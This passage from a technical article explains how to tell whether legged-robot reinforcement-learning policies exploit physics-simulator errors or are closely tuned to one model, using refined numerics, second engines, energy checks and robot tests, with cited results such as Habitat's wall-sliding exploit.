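Contact softness is the hardest of the three settings to interpret, because real floors can be soft too. On the spring floor, a standing robot sinks until the upward force equals its weight. A 10-kilogram robot sinks about 1 centimetre on contacts with a combined stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, and about 1 millimetre if they are ten times as stiff. A gait that bounces well on the softer contacts may be a good gait for a real sprung floor.

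Researchers use the same setting to imitate real ground. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies MuJoCo's contact time constant from 0.02 to 0.4 seconds to make a humanoid's feet sink as they would on soft terrain. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) sets it to 0.1 as part of a test on unfamiliar ground. Softening the contact is therefore a physical perturbation. Stiffening it is a better test of exploitation when the task is meant to have a rigid floor, but a policy can also fail that test because it is closely tuned to a springy floor.

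The other settings can also change more than the numerics. Schwarke and colleagues point out that the spring floor's behaviour depends on the time step and the mass of the objects. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the time step was limited because the neural network that imitated the motors became unstable, even though the physics remained stable.

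As a control for this problem, Zhou and colleagues capped the speed at which PhysX separates overlapping objects. A brief cap on one object changed no outcomes in 133 error-free episodes. When the cap applied throughout, one policy's success rate on a basket task fell from 90% to 50%, so the cap had changed the task.

### Changing the robot, then the engine

The next step is to change masses, friction, motor strength and delay. If a policy kept its return with refined numerics but loses it when the torso is 10% heavier, close tuning is the more likely explanation. Retraining can support this diagnosis. If the algorithm regains its lead when it trains on the heavier robot, it can find a good gait for either body, even though each policy suits only one. For a suspected exploit, retraining in the corrected simulator tests whether the algorithm can reach the old score without the exploit.

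Moving the policy to a second physics engine changes the contact model, solver and integrator together. The term "sim-to-sim transfer" does not always refer to this test. Hamed and colleagues use it for changing physical parameters within MuJoCo, which belongs to the previous step.

An error specific to one engine should disappear in another, but the result also depends on each engine's settings. Zhou and colleagues placed their can in 300 positions inside the basket, with no robot present. PhysX threw the can out in 91% of cases and MuJoCo in 5%. Shortening MuJoCo's contact time constant from 20 to 8 milliseconds raised its rate to 42%. A third engine, Bullet, behaved much like MuJoCo by default, but strengthening its error correction made it push the can out ten times as fast.

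Some policies still work in a simulation backend they were not trained on. *UniLab* (2026) moved policies in both directions between two backends. The success rate stayed at 100% for locomotion, a dance and a wall flip, and fell from 97–100% to 91–92% for a shuttle run. The tests kept the reward weights from training, so a change in the reward could not have caused the drop.

A failure in the second engine is harder to interpret. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) notes that MuJoCo has stricter default friction and damping than Isaac Lab, another simulator, so moving a policy between them with the default settings changes the properties of the floor and joints as well as the engine.

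*A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) ran the same policy in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. The robot's heading oscillated in Isaac Gym, and its feet drifted in MuJoCo. Tuning MuJoCo's friction almost eliminated the drift, but the paper attributed the improvement to unrealistic grip. Adjusting the engines until the policy works would therefore defeat the purpose of comparing them. It is better to match friction, damping, motor behaviour and control frequency before running the policy, using simple motions such as dropping the robot or swinging one leg.

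Variation between seeds can be mistaken for a difference between engines. In *PhySA* (2026), which adds a reward for smooth movement, one run on MuJoCo's Humanoid reduced joint acceleration by 59.5%. Three replications in the same engine reduced it by an average of 7.2%, which was not significant, and three runs in Isaac reduced it by an average of 2.2%. Someone who compared only the original run with the Isaac runs might have blamed the engine, although most of the gain had already disappeared in the MuJoCo replications.

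### Testing on a robot

A physical test is the most expensive step and can damage the robot, so it makes sense to leave it until last. *HuMBLE* (2026) trained its policies in Isaac Lab, tested them again in MuJoCo, then ran them on three humanoids and compared their errors in following commands with those in simulation.

Only tests on the robot can expose errors that every simulator shares. For example, Raffin and colleagues' quadruped simulation omitted motor dynamics, and a smaller time step would only have solved the same incomplete equations more accurately.

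These are the most likely explanations for the main patterns of results. "Holds" means that the policy loses no more than comparable policies do.

| Refined numerics | Changed physical parameters | Matched second engine | Robot | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Holds | Fails | Not needed yet | Exploitation of a numerical or contact error |
| Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds only if the model is accurate | Close tuning to one model |
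| Fails | Fails | Fails | Not needed yet | Exploitation or a very small stability margin |
| Holds | Holds | Fails | Not needed yet | A flaw in one engine's contact model, or settings that still differ |
| Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails | Something both simulators leave out, such as motor dynamics or delay |
| Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | A sound gait that is robust to the changes tested |

The pattern in the third row is common enough to matter, because a gait on the edge of falling can fail after any small change. Measuring the movement directly helps settle such cases.

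### Checking energy, forces and gait

Free energy is the clearest sign of exploitation. On a fixed floor, over one or more full strides,

gain in kinetic and potential energy ≤ work done by the motors

The motors' work is the sum of torque × joint speed × time step over all joints and steps. The calculation must also include springs in the joints or floor, which can store energy and return it later. Friction and damping can only remove energy. If the robot gains more energy than its motors supplied, and the excess shrinks as the time step is reduced, the engine's errors are supplying some of the energy, as they did when the can in the basket gained 2.4 joules with no robot touching it.

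Penetration depth and contact force are worth checking at the same moments. A brief, very large upward force after a foot has sunk deep into the floor resembles the exploit Cheney and colleagues found. Joint limits are also worth checking. Many simulators enforce them with soft forces, so a policy can slam a joint into its stop and bounce off, which might break a physical robot.

*Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines several such checks in RoboGauge, a MuJoCo test suite for quadrupeds. RoboGauge measures motor power, how far joints exceed their soft limits, how smoothly torques change, and how close the feet are to slipping. It also measures balance using the zero moment point, roughly the point on the ground where the total contact force acts.

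RoboGauge combines its measurements with a weighted geometric mean, so one bad result lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average. For example, if seven of eight equally weighted measurements are 0.9 and the other is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.80 and the geometric mean is 0.68. These measurements can reveal movements that would damage a robot, but a policy can score badly on them without exploiting the physics engine.

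A person also needs to review what automatic checks flag. SimuGuard flags objects that move faster after a contact than gravity or the robot could have caused. On one task, engineers agreed that 37 of 40 flagged clips looked physically implausible, but on two other benchmarks, only 26% and 30% of the flags they checked were real errors. SimuGuard's rule would need adapting for locomotion, because a legged robot pushes against the ground all the time. Slow-motion video is still worth watching, particularly to spot feet that vibrate or body parts that pass through the floor.

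### Sliding along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, provide the clearest measurement of an exploit distorting a ranking. Their wheeled robot had to reach a given point in a room, a navigation task rather than legged locomotion. They trained nine policies with a distributed version of PPO, varying the sensors and the training simulator. Each policy ran 45 times in a real room with cardboard obstacles and 45 times in a scanned copy of that room in Habitat, a navigation simulator.

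In the Habitat simulator, a robot that hit a wall slid along it, but the real robot stopped. The main score, SPL, rewards reaching the goal by a short path. Habitat measured each slide as a straight line between its start and end, even if the line passed through a wall, so a policy could record a path shorter than the shortest possible one.

The researchers switched off sliding in the test simulator without retraining the policies:

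| Agreement between simulator and robot | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Correlation of success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

Kendall's tau for the agreement on SPL rose from 0.5 to about 0.72. One policy that had trained with sliding scored 0.80 in the original simulator, tied for second place. It scored 0.44 with sliding off and 0.58 on the robot, where it came sixth. A different policy came first in all three rankings, so the exploit changed the order only below first place, but it also reduced the winner's lead in simulation from 0.06 to 0.01.

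Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of sliding and motion noise and chose the one that agreed best with the robot. They measured the improvement on the same nine policies they used to make that choice, so some of it may not carry over to new policies. The correlation for success was also low partly because eight of the nine policies succeeded almost every time in the original simulator, which left hardly any differences to compare.

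A drop in score does not prove that a policy learned to exploit the error. Switching off sliding lowered SPL by an average of 0.20 for the three policies trained with it, but also by an average of 0.13 for the six trained without it, because sliding helps any policy that bumps into walls. The two groups also trained with different amounts of motion noise, so the gap between them may not come entirely from sliding.

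*What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) reports that sliding was still enabled by default in Habitat, and that one published method, FGPrompt, was trained and tested with it enabled.

### Whether the order holds for legged robots

Wu and colleagues compared their own method with three others on a Unitree Go2 quadruped. All four trained in Isaac Gym with randomized physics. RoboGauge then scored them in MuJoCo on several terrains, with varied payloads, friction, delays and sensor noise:

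| Method | RoboGauge score | Sideways pulls survived (of 20) | Stairs completed (of 85) | 30 cm obstacle climbed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' method | 0.671 | 18 | 85 | 17 |
| CTS | 0.579 | 11 | 18 | 0 |
| HIM | 0.538 | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.505 | 7 | 12 | 0 |

The order held for the pulls, but CTS and HIM changed places on the stairs, giving a tau of 0.67. The leader is clear in every test, but 11, 8 and 7 successes out of 20 are too close to rank the others with confidence. Each method also had only one policy on the robot, the best of three seeds by RoboGauge score. The terrain difficulty the policies reached in training was a poorer guide, since the eventual winner did not always lead on it. These results support testing in a second engine under varied conditions, but they do not show that a nominal ranking would have held.

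Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, found less encouraging results on a Unitree G1 humanoid. They ranked 13 checkpoints from two training runs of one algorithm while the robot stepped in place. Training reward in Isaac Gym had a negative rank correlation with reward on the robot. Reward in a MuJoCo copy of the test correlated slightly better, but the correlation was still below 0.25. With 13 policies, it would need to be about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level.

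They then tested five checkpoints on a floor covered with foam pads, baseballs and frisbees, and compared the results with those from a MuJoCo test that pushed the robot's feet and ankles. The two rankings agreed perfectly when the reward covered posture, joint movement and staying upright, but their correlation was −0.3 when it covered only a steady, upright torso. Checkpoints from the end of training may be closer in quality than rival algorithms, and therefore harder to rank.

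Khor and Weng's remedy was to replace the average simulated reward with a pessimistic estimate that gives more weight to the worst states. This raised the correlation from −0.3 to as much as 0.9 in the second test. The improvement depended on how pessimistic the estimate was, and the best setting became clear only after the robot tests.

*PolySim* (2025) reports a reversal between simulators. In Isaac Gym, humanoid policies trained there imitated every test motion, while policies trained in Genesis imitated 4.3%. In Isaac Sim, where neither group had trained, the Genesis policies succeeded on 72.1% and the Isaac Gym policies on 32.1%. The comparison is between training simulators rather than algorithms, but it shows how much a policy can benefit from being tested in the simulator it was trained in. The G1 comparison by Chen and colleagues used only simulated tests, so it cannot show whether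 the order would hold on the robot.

### What agreement would establish

If a simulated ranking matches the ranking on a robot, the simulator is a useful guide to which of those methods works better on that robot and task, but its scores may still be inaccurate. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulated copy of a robot arm's workspace ranked three policies correctly on both tasks, but mostly understated their success rates by 7 to 14 percentage points. A random order of three policies would be correct one time in six.

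How closely simulated results agree with real ones depends on the simulator and the test. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared vision systems for robot hands and arms. Scores on CortexBench, an existing simulated benchmark, had a correlation of −0.475 with performance on the real robots, while scores from simulations built to match the real experiments had a correlation of 0.895.

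Agreement doesn't rule out exploitation either. If an error adds 500 points to every policy's return, the order stays the same. Repairing an error may also change the order only among policies with similar scores. Zhou and colleagues found that PhysX as released ranked the wrong policy first among five robot-arm policies, while the repaired engine gave the same order as the real robot. But the top two policies succeeded in about 97% and 98% of episodes in the repaired engine, and that gap is too small to rank them reliably. On another benchmark, correcting for errors didn't change the order of eight policies, and that order had a correlation of 0.81 with the real ranking.

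Researchers cannot check the standard MuJoCo leaderboards directly against hardware, because HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d do not correspond to actual robots. They could instead train the same algorithms on an accurate model of a real quadruped, run the resulting policies on the robot, and compare the algorithms' ranking there with their ranking on HalfCheetah. Agreement across several robots would be evidence that the leaderboard helps in choosing an algorithm. Researchers would still need the tests of numerics, forces and energy to show that the leading HalfCheetah policy has a physically possible gait.
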